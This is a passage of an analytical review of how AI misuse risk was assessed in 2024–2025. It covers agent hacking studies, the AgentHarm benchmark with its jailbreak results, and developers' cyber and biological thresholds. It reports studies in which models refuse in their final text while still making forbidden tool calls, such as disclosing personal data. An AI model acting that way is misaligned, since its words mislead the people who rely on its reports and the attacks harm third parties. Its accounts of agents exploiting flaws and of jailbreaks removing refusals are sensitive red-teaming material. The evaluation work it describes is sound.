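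The models also had no tools. RAND's cells used a plain chat interface. OpenAI turned off GPT-4's browsing and data analysis for security reasons, but said these tools could have made the model noticeably more useful. In both trials the model answered questions while people did the research and the writing, so neither trial could measure execution uplift.

RAND's design would have missed much of the agent's advantage anyway. In the invented attack, most of that advantage came from saved labour, but RAND gave every cell the same maximum number of hours and judged one plan from each. A cell that finished in half the time would have gained nothing unless it used the remaining hours to improve its plan. This omission mattered less in early 2024 than it would later, because GPT-4 agents still failed at most long tasks.

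### The marginal-risk argument

A month after the two trials, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) turned the reasoning behind them into a general method. The paper was about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Some researchers and policymakers considered open release too dangerous because developers cannot monitor how people use these models or take them back. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the relevant quantity was marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what people can already do with existing technology or closed models, after accounting for existing defences.

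Their method has six steps, illustrated here with phishing:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish the existing risk. Scammers were sending phishing emails long before language models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds. If filters stop a fraudulent email regardless of who or what wrote it, a model that writes more of them may add little.
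5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, against these steps. They judged six of the studies incomplete and insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not say the studies were wrong.

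They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had good tools, there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for this purpose, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent. Such images had existed since Photoshop, but open models let people with no expertise make them of specific individuals, users could easily remove the safeguards, and there were already real victims.

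The baseline for finding security flaws was specialised software, and the baseline for sexual images was photo editing and older face-swapping tools. So the marginal-risk argument does not require a comparison with a search engine. That comparison suited the biological trials because the worry was about information. A threat model in which an agent does the attacker's work would need a baseline that includes other ways of getting the work done.

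Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse. They wanted governments to fund better research and to consider further intervention if it revealed a significant marginal risk. That intervention might strengthen defences at the targets of attacks rather than restrict the models. They also warned against making developers responsible for what others do with an open model, because developers have little control over it. They favoured acting against the distribution of sexual images and of models adapted to make them, because the general models already ran on ordinary laptops and could not be recalled.

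They acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of release and can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of. Their low estimate for finding security flaws was for the models of early 2024, and it assumed that defenders would keep their access to better tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues cite both biological trials as finding that language models do "not significantly increase" access to dangerous information. This is accurate in the statistical sense, but readers could easily take it to mean that the increase was small, which RAND's trial was too small to establish. If regulators wait for proof of marginal risk, small trials will tend to favour release, whether or not the model is dangerous. Requiring proof of safety would block even safe models, because no trial can rule out every small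 increase in risk, and the benefits of open release would be lost. Developers cannot recall a model's weights, so the case for caution is stronger for releasing them than for offering a chatbot that the developer can switch off.

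## The experiments of 2024 in which models acted

In the biological trials of January 2024, researchers scored plans that people had written with a chatbot's help. Later that year, researchers began giving models tools and a harmful task, and scoring their actions to test whether they would carry out the task for the person directing them, and how well. Kinniment and colleagues had scored agents' actions in 2023, but mainly to find out whether a model could survive and replicate on its own.

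### Attacks on test websites

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign built isolated test websites with a total of 15 security flaws. They gave their agent a browser, a command line, a Python environment and six public documents about web security. They told it to hack the site but not which flaw to look for. Each attempt had a goal, such as obtaining private user data, and a ten-minute limit. They gave the agent five attempts at each flaw and counted the flaw as exploited if any attempt succeeded, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

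Using GPT-4, the agent exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) within five attempts each. With GPT-3.5 it exploited one, and with eight open models it exploited none. GPT-4's success rate per attempt was 42.7%. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, the agent would have exploited about 94% of the flaws within five attempts. The real figure was lower because attempts at the same flaw tended to succeed or fail together. The agent succeeded on every attempt at two of the easiest flaws and failed on every attempt at four others, so more attempts would probably have added little.

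The harder attacks took many steps. One needed 44 actions on average, including approaches that the agent tried and abandoned. But the agent depended heavily on its scaffold. Without the documents and detailed instructions, its success rate fell to 13%, so its results partly reflected the researchers' skill.

The group then picked about 50 live websites that looked old and poorly maintained. The agent found a flaw in one of them, a site that held no personal information. Nobody knew how many of the 50 had flaws, so this doesn't give a success rate, but the result is much weaker than on the test sites.

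Chris Rohlf, a security specialist, made a more basic objection in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). He pointed out that existing tools already find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by trying many inputs, and that the group had not compared its agent with any of them. The group had also said very little about how the test sites worked. The study shows that GPT-4 could carry out some attacks, but not that it gave attackers anything they didn't already have.

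### Attacks on known vulnerabilities

Two months later, four of the five researchers moved on to real software. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly known flaws in open-source programs and reproduced them in an isolated environment. Such flaws are dangerous because many users are slow to install the fix. This agent had a browser, web search, a command line, a file editor and a code environment, and it could read the official description of each flaw. The researchers again allowed five attempts and checked by hand whether the agent had succeeded.

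GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%), with a success rate of 40% per attempt. Nine other models and two widely used open-source scanners exploited none, although the researchers couldn't run the scanners on several of the flaws. GPT-4's successes included nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended, so it was not simply reproducing that data.

When the researchers withheld the descriptions of the vulnerabilities, the GPT-4 agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those. It could often complete an attack when it had the descriptions, so its success depended largely on somebody else having found the weakness first.

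Rohlf (2024) objected to this study too, reporting in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that public exploits existed for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long. The official US vulnerability database linked to these exploits, and the agent could search the web, so it might have fetched working code instead of writing its own. GPT-4 failed when Rohlf gave it one of the descriptions without web access, because the description left out a detail that the public exploits supplied.

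The choice of targets was another problem. Thousands of vulnerabilities come to light each year, and the group kept only a few that it could reproduce. Rohlf suspected that this made the results misleading, since flaws that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to exploit. Outsiders couldn't check this, because the group published neither its code nor the agent's outputs. It withheld its prompts from general release at OpenAI's request.

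Rohlf's objection is strong evidence against the idea that GPT-4 could devise exploits, but a threat model should still consider the result. If the agent found a public exploit, adapted it and ran it, it provided execution uplift without information uplift.

It is less clear how much labour the agent saved. Fang and colleagues put the cost of the agent at $8.80 per successful exploit, including failed attempts, and the cost of a human expert at $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. This comparison leaves out the time spent building the agent and checking its results. An expert who had a short public exploit might also need much less than half an hour. Rohlf agreed that language models are good at scaling up tedious manual work, but noted that attackers already had many tools for automating it. Measuring the agent's contribution would have required a control group of people using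 those tools and the same public exploits.

Other specialists doubted how independent such agents were. Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, quoted by Gregory (2024) on an IBM blog, saw language models as a "co-pilot for hacking" that still needed human instruction. That was a reasonable description at the time, though it doesn't rule out execution uplift.

The Illinois group soon reported that teams of agents could exploit flaws nobody had described to them, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*. A later version of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) notes that these teams again relied on undisclosed background documents, and that removing the documents cut the success rate to about a quarter. The doubt about models' ability to write exploits is now outdated. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos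 Preview had autonomously built 8 working exploits across 18 recent security patches for Firefox.

### AgentHarm

The Illinois studies covered only hacking, and GPT-4 did not refuse to take part. In October 2024 Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, released a much broader test, *AgentHarm*. It contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories: fraud, cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, copyright, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism. Each task has a detailed and an open-ended version, each with or without a hint about which tool to use first, which makes 440 tasks in all.

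The team wrote 104 synthetic tools that imitate search engines, email, social media, a command line and so on. They return prepared results and affect nothing outside the test. In one task, the user tells the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. The search tool returns the same invented sites for any query containing the word "passport". Synthetic tools make the test safe and cheap to run, but they also make the crime much easier than it would be in reality.

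Most of the scoring uses fixed rules. For the passport task, the program checks whether the agent used all the expected tools, used them in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model then judges only whether the email orders the passport with the right details. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit. Every task also has a harmless version, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which shows how well the model performs when it has no reason to refuse.

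A separate judge decides whether the agent refused. The team kept this result apart from the harm score because neither measure can replace the other. An agent may refuse only after using several tools and doing some of the harm. It may also agree to everything and do it badly, which is common with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks leave a model willing but less capable, so a test that counted only refusals would overstate the danger.

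| Model | Refused | Harm score | Harm score on tasks not refused | Refused with jailbreak | Harm score with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 0.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 91.0% | 16.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 80.5% |

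GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never refused, but it often invented details or used tools in the wrong order. GPT-4o refused about half the tasks and did the rest well. GPT-4o is therefore more useful to an attacker who can remove its refusals, and a single jailbreak template removed most of them. The jailbreak only slightly reduced the models' competence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once jailbroken, scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it accepted and 82.0% on their harmless counterparts. When Andriushchenko and colleagues let the jailbroken Claude try each task five times and kept the best result, its harm score rose from 65.1% to 79.7%.

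AgentHarm's scores measure willingness and basic competence, not how much damage an agent could do, so they are better evidence about safeguards than about uplift. For example, emailing an invented forger does not show that an agent can get a passport. The tasks are easy by design, the user never steps in to correct the agent, and no people attempted the tasks for comparison.

### Refusing in words but not in actions

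For 76 of the tasks, AgentHarm also included similar requests that a chatbot could satisfy with a single answer. Without a jailbreak, all four models tested refused these more often than the agent tasks. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50.0% of the agent tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 95.5% and 88.6%. The requests were not identical, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Still, the results suggested that developers had trained models to refuse in conversation and that this training only partly carried over to tool use.

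*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested for a more specific failure, in which a model refuses in words but performs the forbidden action in the same run. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools from six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, the models faced two legitimate requests and seven scenarios in which a user sought forbidden data or actions, mostly with a jailbreak. The researchers varied the phrasing, the monitoring and the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). They repeated every test three times and collected 17,420 usable results.

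Fixed rules determined whether a model had attempted a forbidden action. A run counted as a gap if the model made such an attempt but its final message refused the request and disclosed no personal data. The table shows results for the harmful scenarios under a neutral system prompt. In the remaining runs, the model attempted a forbidden action but neither refused nor disclosed data.

| Model | No forbidden action | Forbidden action, refusal in text | Forbidden action, personal data disclosed |
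|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 21% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 4% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 4% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 8% | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 7% | 57% |

The gap between refusing in text and refusing in action was widest for GPT-5.2 when the system prompt encouraged tool use. In 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in text (79.3%), it also attempted a forbidden action. Claude's rate under the same prompt was 7.2%. A prompt that stressed safety narrowed the gap but still left 219 such cases across the six models, or about 5% of the harmful runs under that prompt. Such a prompt offers little protection if the attacker builds the agent, because the attacker then writes the system prompt.

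The 79.3% figure may include cases in which a model looked up confidential records, then recognised the problem and declined to pass them on, since tool calls come before the final message. Cartagena and Teixeira count these cases as violations because the query has already reached the database. In a misuse threat model, whether they should count depends on the action. A late refusal can still keep records from the attacker, but it can't recall an email or a payment. In most of the table's failures, the model didn't refuse at all.

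Claude's lead is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because under the neutral prompt Claude used no tools in 74% of runs, which made those runs automatically safe. In runs with at least one tool call, the models avoided forbidden actions only 11% to 24% of the time, depending on the model. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced the disclosure of personal data for all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they tried.

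Later studies make it harder to explain the gap as models reconsidering after they act. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which tested open models on plain harmful requests, 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a refusal in the same turn. The models refused requests they had just acted on, apparently before seeing any result.

Another study, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), compared five open models' responses to matched requests in separate runs with and without tools. When given tools, the models made unsafe tool calls for between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model. The model at 10% seldom used tools for anything. The researchers recorded the calls but did not execute them, so the study shows what the models attempted, not whether the attempts would have worked.

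Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, reused AgentHarm's requests on eight open models. All eight refused less often when told to act through tools, with drops of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 94.1% of requests in conversation to 9.6% with tools, while Gemma-4-12B went from 93.5% to 78.0%. A developer who tested only conversation would have thought the two models about equally safe. Refusals fell in every model once the tools were visible, even when the model was told to answer in prose.

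One possible explanation is that safety training mostly rewards refusals in text, and choosing a tool depends on partly different processes inside the model. Rodríguez and colleagues found some support for this. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, but a request had to register as more harmful before the models refused. The comparison is imperfect because a language model judged the conversations, while a program checked for tool calls. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where they could, which might have changed the results.

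The evidence on the most capable models is patchier. The trade publication TechInformed described a May 2026 paper in which six of eight frontier models almost never refused offensive security tasks when acting as agents. Some of those tasks had legitimate uses, so refusing was not always right. The exceptions were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex. But GPT-5.2 also had the widest gap in Cartagena and Teixeira's test, which suggests that a developer can't infer an agent's behavior in one setting from its refusals in another. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of longer runs that includes GPT-5.6, separately measures failures that follow a refusal.

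### How much of the information picture survived

The tool experiments did the most to weaken the assumption that developers could prevent a model from helping with misuse by preventing it from answering harmful questions. A model could pass the red-team test in Anthropic's first policy by refusing in conversation, yet still perform a harmful action when it had tools. Developers therefore needed to test the actions directly.

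The experiments also weakened the assumption that a model adds little risk if everything it knows is already public. Rohlf's strongest point against the April study was that anyone could find the exploits with a web search. RAND's researchers had found much the same about the biological answers in their chat logs, which was reassuring because the attackers still had to do everything themselves. Public availability is less reassuring when the agent can run what it finds. OpenAI's 2023 framework reserved its lowest cyber level for models that could not execute any part of an operation, and after April 2024 that description no longer fitted GPT-4 with tools. It was still unknown whether GPT-4 met the next level's example of halving a skilled person's time, since nobody had timed skilled people with and without the agent.

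The 2024 agent experiments still needed a baseline. They gave models tools, which the biological trials had not done, but lacked the control groups used in those trials. The Illinois cost estimates were the closest comparison with human attackers, and they relied on the researchers' own guesses about how long an expert would take. People also chose the targets, built the scaffolds and, in the April study, supplied the descriptions that nearly all the successes depended on. Later tests on simulated networks required agents to combine more of these steps.

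The Illinois studies covered only hacking, and AgentHarm includes only tasks that an agent can complete digitally, so the experiments did not weaken the argument that physical work limits biological and chemical attacks.

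## How frameworks began to count automation and cost, 2024 to 2025

The threat models of 2023 focused on the information a model could give an attacker. Experiments in 2024 showed that a model with tools could also do some of the attacker's work. Developers rewrote their frameworks between May 2024 and September 2025, and their cyber thresholds increasingly described models that automate attacks or make them cheaper. Their biological thresholds changed much less.

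### From enabling an amateur to cutting the cost

In May 2024 Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced Critical Capability Levels, abilities that could create a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Two of them concerned cyberattacks. A model would reach the "enablement" level if it could let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure. It would reach the "autonomy" level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations.

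A model could reach the autonomy level without giving anyone a new ability. Google acknowledged that people with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, but it was concerned that automation would "significantly lower the costs" and let attackers work at scale. The agent in the invented five-step attack produced most of its extra successes in this way.

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in February 2025, and version 3.0 in September. The table gives shortened wording for the cyber levels in each.

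| Version | Attacks on poorly defended organisations | High-impact attacks | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Fully automates opportunistic attacks | Enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks | None stated |
| February 2025 | "Drastically" reduces the cost of end-to-end attacks, for example through full automation | Reduces overall cost or resources by "an order of magnitude or more" | AI technology and tools of 2024 (high-impact attacks only) |
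| September 2025 | No separate level | Gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI |

In February 2025, Google removed references to amateurs from its framework's cyber levels. It now expected a model at the high-impact level to help "fairly well-resourced threat actors", who might learn nothing from the model but could attack at a tenth of the cost. Full automation, which the May 2024 wording had required, became an example. The agent in the invented attack does four of the five steps, so it would not have met the earlier requirement. Under the February wording, cutting the attacker's labour from 100 hours to 10 could well count as a drastic reduction.

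The order-of-magnitude test required a new model to cut the cost of an attack tenfold from a baseline that included the AI tools of 2024, which made the test harder to meet. If those tools had already halved the cost, a new model would have had to bring it down to a twentieth of the original.

In September Google dropped both the number and the separate level for automated attacks, without explaining why. The new wording is stricter in one respect, because its baseline excludes generative AI, so any help that the models of 2024 already gave now counts towards the total. The wording can also cover automation, since a model that made severe attacks cheaper and therefore more frequent would increase expected harm. But Google did not say how much uplift is "sufficient", and attacks on small, poorly defended organisations now count only if the harm reaches a severe scale. Google acknowledged that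 its assessments would often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### OpenAI's bottlenecks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out in April. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard.

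The table shortens the cyber and biological thresholds and picks out the phrases about bottlenecks and automation.

| Threshold | Shortened definition | On bottlenecks | On automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, High | Allows attackers to scale up, including by automating operations against reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | "automating end-to-end cyber operations" |
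| Cyber, Critical | Develops exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and executes new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | None | "without human intervention"; "execute end-to-end novel strategies" |
| Biological and chemical, High | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat | None | None |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle when connected to equipment | None | "without human intervention" |

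Under OpenAI's 2023 threshold, a model reached High in cybersecurity if it could carry out operations end to end, or develop high-value exploits, without human intervention. Under the 2025 threshold, a model reaches High if it removes whatever keeps attackers from working at a larger scale, for example through automation. The invented agent might now qualify, if the labour of its four steps had kept the attacker from attacking more often. A narrower reading would still exclude it, because both of OpenAI's examples are forms of automation and the first is end to end.

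OpenAI also began to consider cost when choosing which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it with earlier tools at that scale, as that kind of attacker or "for that cost". An old crime can therefore count as new if it becomes much cheaper and is severe enough. But when OpenAI removed the Medium level, it also dropped its example of halving a skilled person's time. As of the end of September 2025, neither OpenAI's nor Google's cyber thresholds gave a figure for how much labour or money a model would have to save an attacker.

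The biological thresholds stayed close to those of 2023. OpenAI's High level still concerns helping people with little training, though the baseline is now the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Google's biological level of February 2025 describes assisting a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols. OpenAI's tests had changed more than the wording of its threshold, and covered whether a model could use tools directly, "such as ordering precursor materials via the Internet", as well as whether it gave useful information.

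Both companies also reorganized how they categorized autonomy. In 2024 Google had classed it as a form of misuse, with a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware. It removed that category in February 2025, on the grounds that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. OpenAI split autonomy into three parts. One of them, "long-range autonomy", is the ability to carry out a task such as a whole cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI considered the threat model for this ability too immature for a formal threshold, and planned to respond with a report on safeguards against a misaligned model. The cyber threshold covered criminals who wanted to delegate an attack to a model.

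### Cyber operations without a threshold

Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024 and revised it twice in the first half of 2025. Version 2.2 (2025) describes a concern about models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". It lists examples, including complex malware and extensive intrusions that are hard to detect, but sets no threshold and does not specify what safeguards a model with such abilities would need.

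Anthropic promised ongoing assessment rather than a set threshold. It would consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider restricting access to the most capable ones. It reasoned that the right threshold was unclear and that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. This is a fair reason to be unsure where to draw the line, but nobody outside Anthropic could tell which test result would lead it to act.

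The missing threshold mattered more than it would have in 2023, because Anthropic had also changed how it treated autonomy. Under the first policy, passing the autonomy tasks, most of which resembled parts of an attack, would have triggered the same ASL-3 safeguards as crossing the misuse threshold. By March 2025, when version 2.1 took effect, Anthropic had replaced those tasks with a checkpoint for ordinary software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead Anthropic to work towards ASL-3 security, which protects a model's weights from theft, but would not require the ASL-3 measures against misuse by customers. An agent could therefore become very useful to hackers without crossing any threshold that required those measures.

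Version 2.2 required better threat models. For each threshold, Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the likely actors, attack pathways, bottlenecks and harms. Cyber operations had no threshold, so the requirement did not cover them. The red-team test for ASL-3 still checked whether attackers could "consistently elicit information", so the 2023 policy's gap for agents remained.

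### Cost in NIST's threat profiles

In the first draft of its misuse guidelines, from July 2024, NIST asked developers to name the worrying capability, the actor and the malicious task in each threat profile. In the second draft, from January 2025, NIST replaced the single task with a chain of tasks and asked developers to state the model's relevance to each. For example, "a criminal gang uses the model for ransomware" would satisfy the first draft, but under the second the developer would also need to say whether the model helps to choose victims, break in or negotiate the ransom.

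Both drafts treat cost as part of the risk. In July NIST advised developers to estimate how much a model would increase the scale or effectiveness of an actor's malicious activity, or reduce its cost, compared with the actor's other resources. It also advised them to set a risk threshold for each profile that accounted for these effects. In January NIST kept the estimate but replaced the separate thresholds with advice to match safeguards to anticipated capabilities, given the organisation's own risk tolerance.

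According to the July draft, developers who count cost should also consider defences that stop an attack however cheap the attempt becomes. If a bank blocks every transfer to a new account for a week, a criminal gains little from an agent that can request a thousand transfers an hour.

### Pricing an attack

In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate these savings in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that attack stages that used to require a lot of time, money or skill will require far less. They compare their method to measuring inflation. Economists track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and the team wanted to track the price of a basket of typical cyberattacks.

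The team drew on databases of major incidents and on more than 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued. These attempts ranged from researching a target's staff to finding sensitive documents among stolen files. From these sources the team derived seven typical attacks, including phishing, malware and the exploitation of flaws unknown to a program's maker. It favoured attacks that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI.

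To find the most expensive phases, the team next studied reports of past breaches and then surveyed ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, such as the WannaCry ransomware and the theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax. The experts estimated the days of labour and the direct expenses, such as hardware, that each phase would require from a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks. For each of the other six, one expert made the assessment and a second commented on it. The team converted labour into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

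Weaponisation, preparing the malicious software or other means of attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. A single case could change the averages a great deal. Excluding the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign lowers the average cost of the final phase, in which attackers do what they came to do, from $525,000 to $16,500.

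The team proposed testing whether AI makes each bottleneck stage cheaper for attackers. Evaluators would compare the model's time with that of a person or conventional tools, and record how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. They would then combine the results into a "cost differential score", which would be higher for models that could lower attackers' costs more.

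In its own, narrower test, the team gave 50 unpublished hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowing up to 30 commands per challenge. The model solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying variations of a failed approach.

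| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malicious software | 30% |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% |

The DeepMind team concluded that this model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities", and that AI at the time mainly increased their speed and scale. The team also argued that evaluators paid too much attention to exploiting flaws and too little to reconnaissance and evasion. The evasion result supports this, but the reconnaissance result hardly does. The percentages are consistent with 6 of 15 challenges, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to the reported 11 of 50. If these counts are right, the model solved only one reconnaissance challenge. Attackers were already using AI for reconnaissance, which is better evidence that it is useful there.

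### What one cheaper stage saves

Suppose an attack takes 100 days of expert labour, and a new model cuts the labour needed for weaponisation by a factor of five. The seven phases below come from Rodriguez and colleagues, and the numbers are invented.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 20 | 20 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the means of attack | 45 | 9 |
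| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 5 | 5 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 10 | 10 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 4 | 4 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6 | 6 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 64 |

The attack as a whole becomes only 36% cheaper. Even if weaponisation cost nothing, 55 days would remain.

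Under the 10% rule, this attack has four bottlenecks: reconnaissance, weaponisation, exploitation and actions on objectives. If AI did all four at no cost, the other three phases would still take 15 days. The cost of the attack would fall by a factor of 6.7, short of the tenfold threshold in Google's February framework. To reach that threshold, AI would also have to reduce the cost of some of the minor phases, which comes close to end-to-end automation.

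The example assumes that the AI always succeeds. Suppose instead that each attempt with the AI takes nine days and works half the time, and that after a failure the attacker does the job by hand, which takes 45 days. Weaponisation then takes an average of 9 + 0.5 × 45 = 31.5 days, and the whole attack takes 86.5 days. Trying the AI first saves labour only if it works more than 20% of the time, since 9 is 20% of 45. If an attempt took one day, mostly spent checking the result, the break-even rate would be about 2%.

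Gemini's 6.25% success rate on exploiting vulnerabilities could mean either a saving or a waste of time for an attacker, depending on the cost of each attempt. The DeepMind team described how to measure cost, reported success rates, and charted potential savings based on them, but did not time the model against people or publish a cost differential score.

The 10% rule can also miss a stage that costs little but usually fails. Writing to an employee to ask for a password might take an afternoon and work once in fifty tries. This stage is a small part of the total cost, but it may determine how often the attack succeeds. The $500,000 salary also matters, because attackers who earn much less would spend a larger share of their budget on hardware and other direct expenses, so their bottlenecks might be different.

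### Vague thresholds and weak links to tests

*DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that Google's document was very short and said it would be "quite disappointing" if nothing stronger followed within months. Google's next version added the order-of-magnitude test, but the test lasted less than eight months.

Most of the remaining thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "sufficient" and "reasonably hardened", which two careful evaluators could read differently. METR (2025) compared developers' frameworks in March 2025 and found no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. In its defence, Google said in February 2025 that the science was young, that it had chosen its levels conservatively, and that it was "not clear" how far they would translate into real harm. A numerical threshold alone would not have solved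 this problem. Google had one for seven months, but its researchers' main public test from that period did not measure costs.

Test scores also do not decide on their own whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. A group of OpenAI's leaders then weighs all the evidence and recommends a decision. The group can therefore discount a flawed test, but outsiders cannot work out the rating from the scores. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its capability levels to get an early warning, then assesses how close the model is to those levels.

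One answer to this criticism was the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each part. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue that a model lacks the ability to create unacceptable cyber risks. The developer starts with specific risk models, derives "proxy tasks" from each to stand in for the real attack, decides how to test them, and connects the results to the original claim. In the example above, the developer would have to explain why a particular challenge represents weaponisation, and why a model that fails it would not save an attacker much work.

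A critic could then dispute a particular step instead of the whole conclusion. But the template cannot make up for missing evidence, and Goemans and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. For an agent that saves labour, the missing evidence was mostly about how long a skilled attacker takes to complete the same stage with ordinary tools, and how much time goes into checking and correcting the agent's work.

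## Risk assessments of products that browse, run code and operate computers, 2024 to 2025

While developers were rewriting their thresholds, they were also releasing the kind of product that had made this necessary. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. Over the next nine months OpenAI released three agents: Operator, which used websites; deep research, which searched the web and wrote reports; and ChatGPT agent, which combined the two. In their published risk assessments, both companies described misuse that was mostly fraud, spam and invasion of privacy. ChatGPT agent was the only one of these products to which its developer applied the safeguards meant for a dangerous biological capability.

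| Product | Release | New abilities | Misuse risks the developer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | October 2024 | Operates a computer from screenshots | Election interference, spam |
| Operator | January 2025 | Uses websites for a customer | Illicit purchases, fraud, searches for sensitive personal data |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Searches the web over many steps, analyses data with code | Profiles of private people, detailed guidance for violence |
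| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Both of OpenAI's earlier agents, plus a command line and links to a user's files and accounts | Invasion of privacy, regulated goods and gambling, account transfers, biological weapons |

### Computer use and Operator

With computer use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could look at screenshots, move the cursor and type. Anthropic's announcement, *Developing a computer use model*, argues that this mostly makes it easier for a model to use its existing skills and does little to improve them. Anthropic therefore expected present-day harms rather than catastrophic ones, and kept the model at ASL-2. This reasoning makes sense if the danger is information, because computer use adds nothing to a model's knowledge, but it makes less sense for execution uplift, which can grow a great deal when a model gets new ways to use existing skills.

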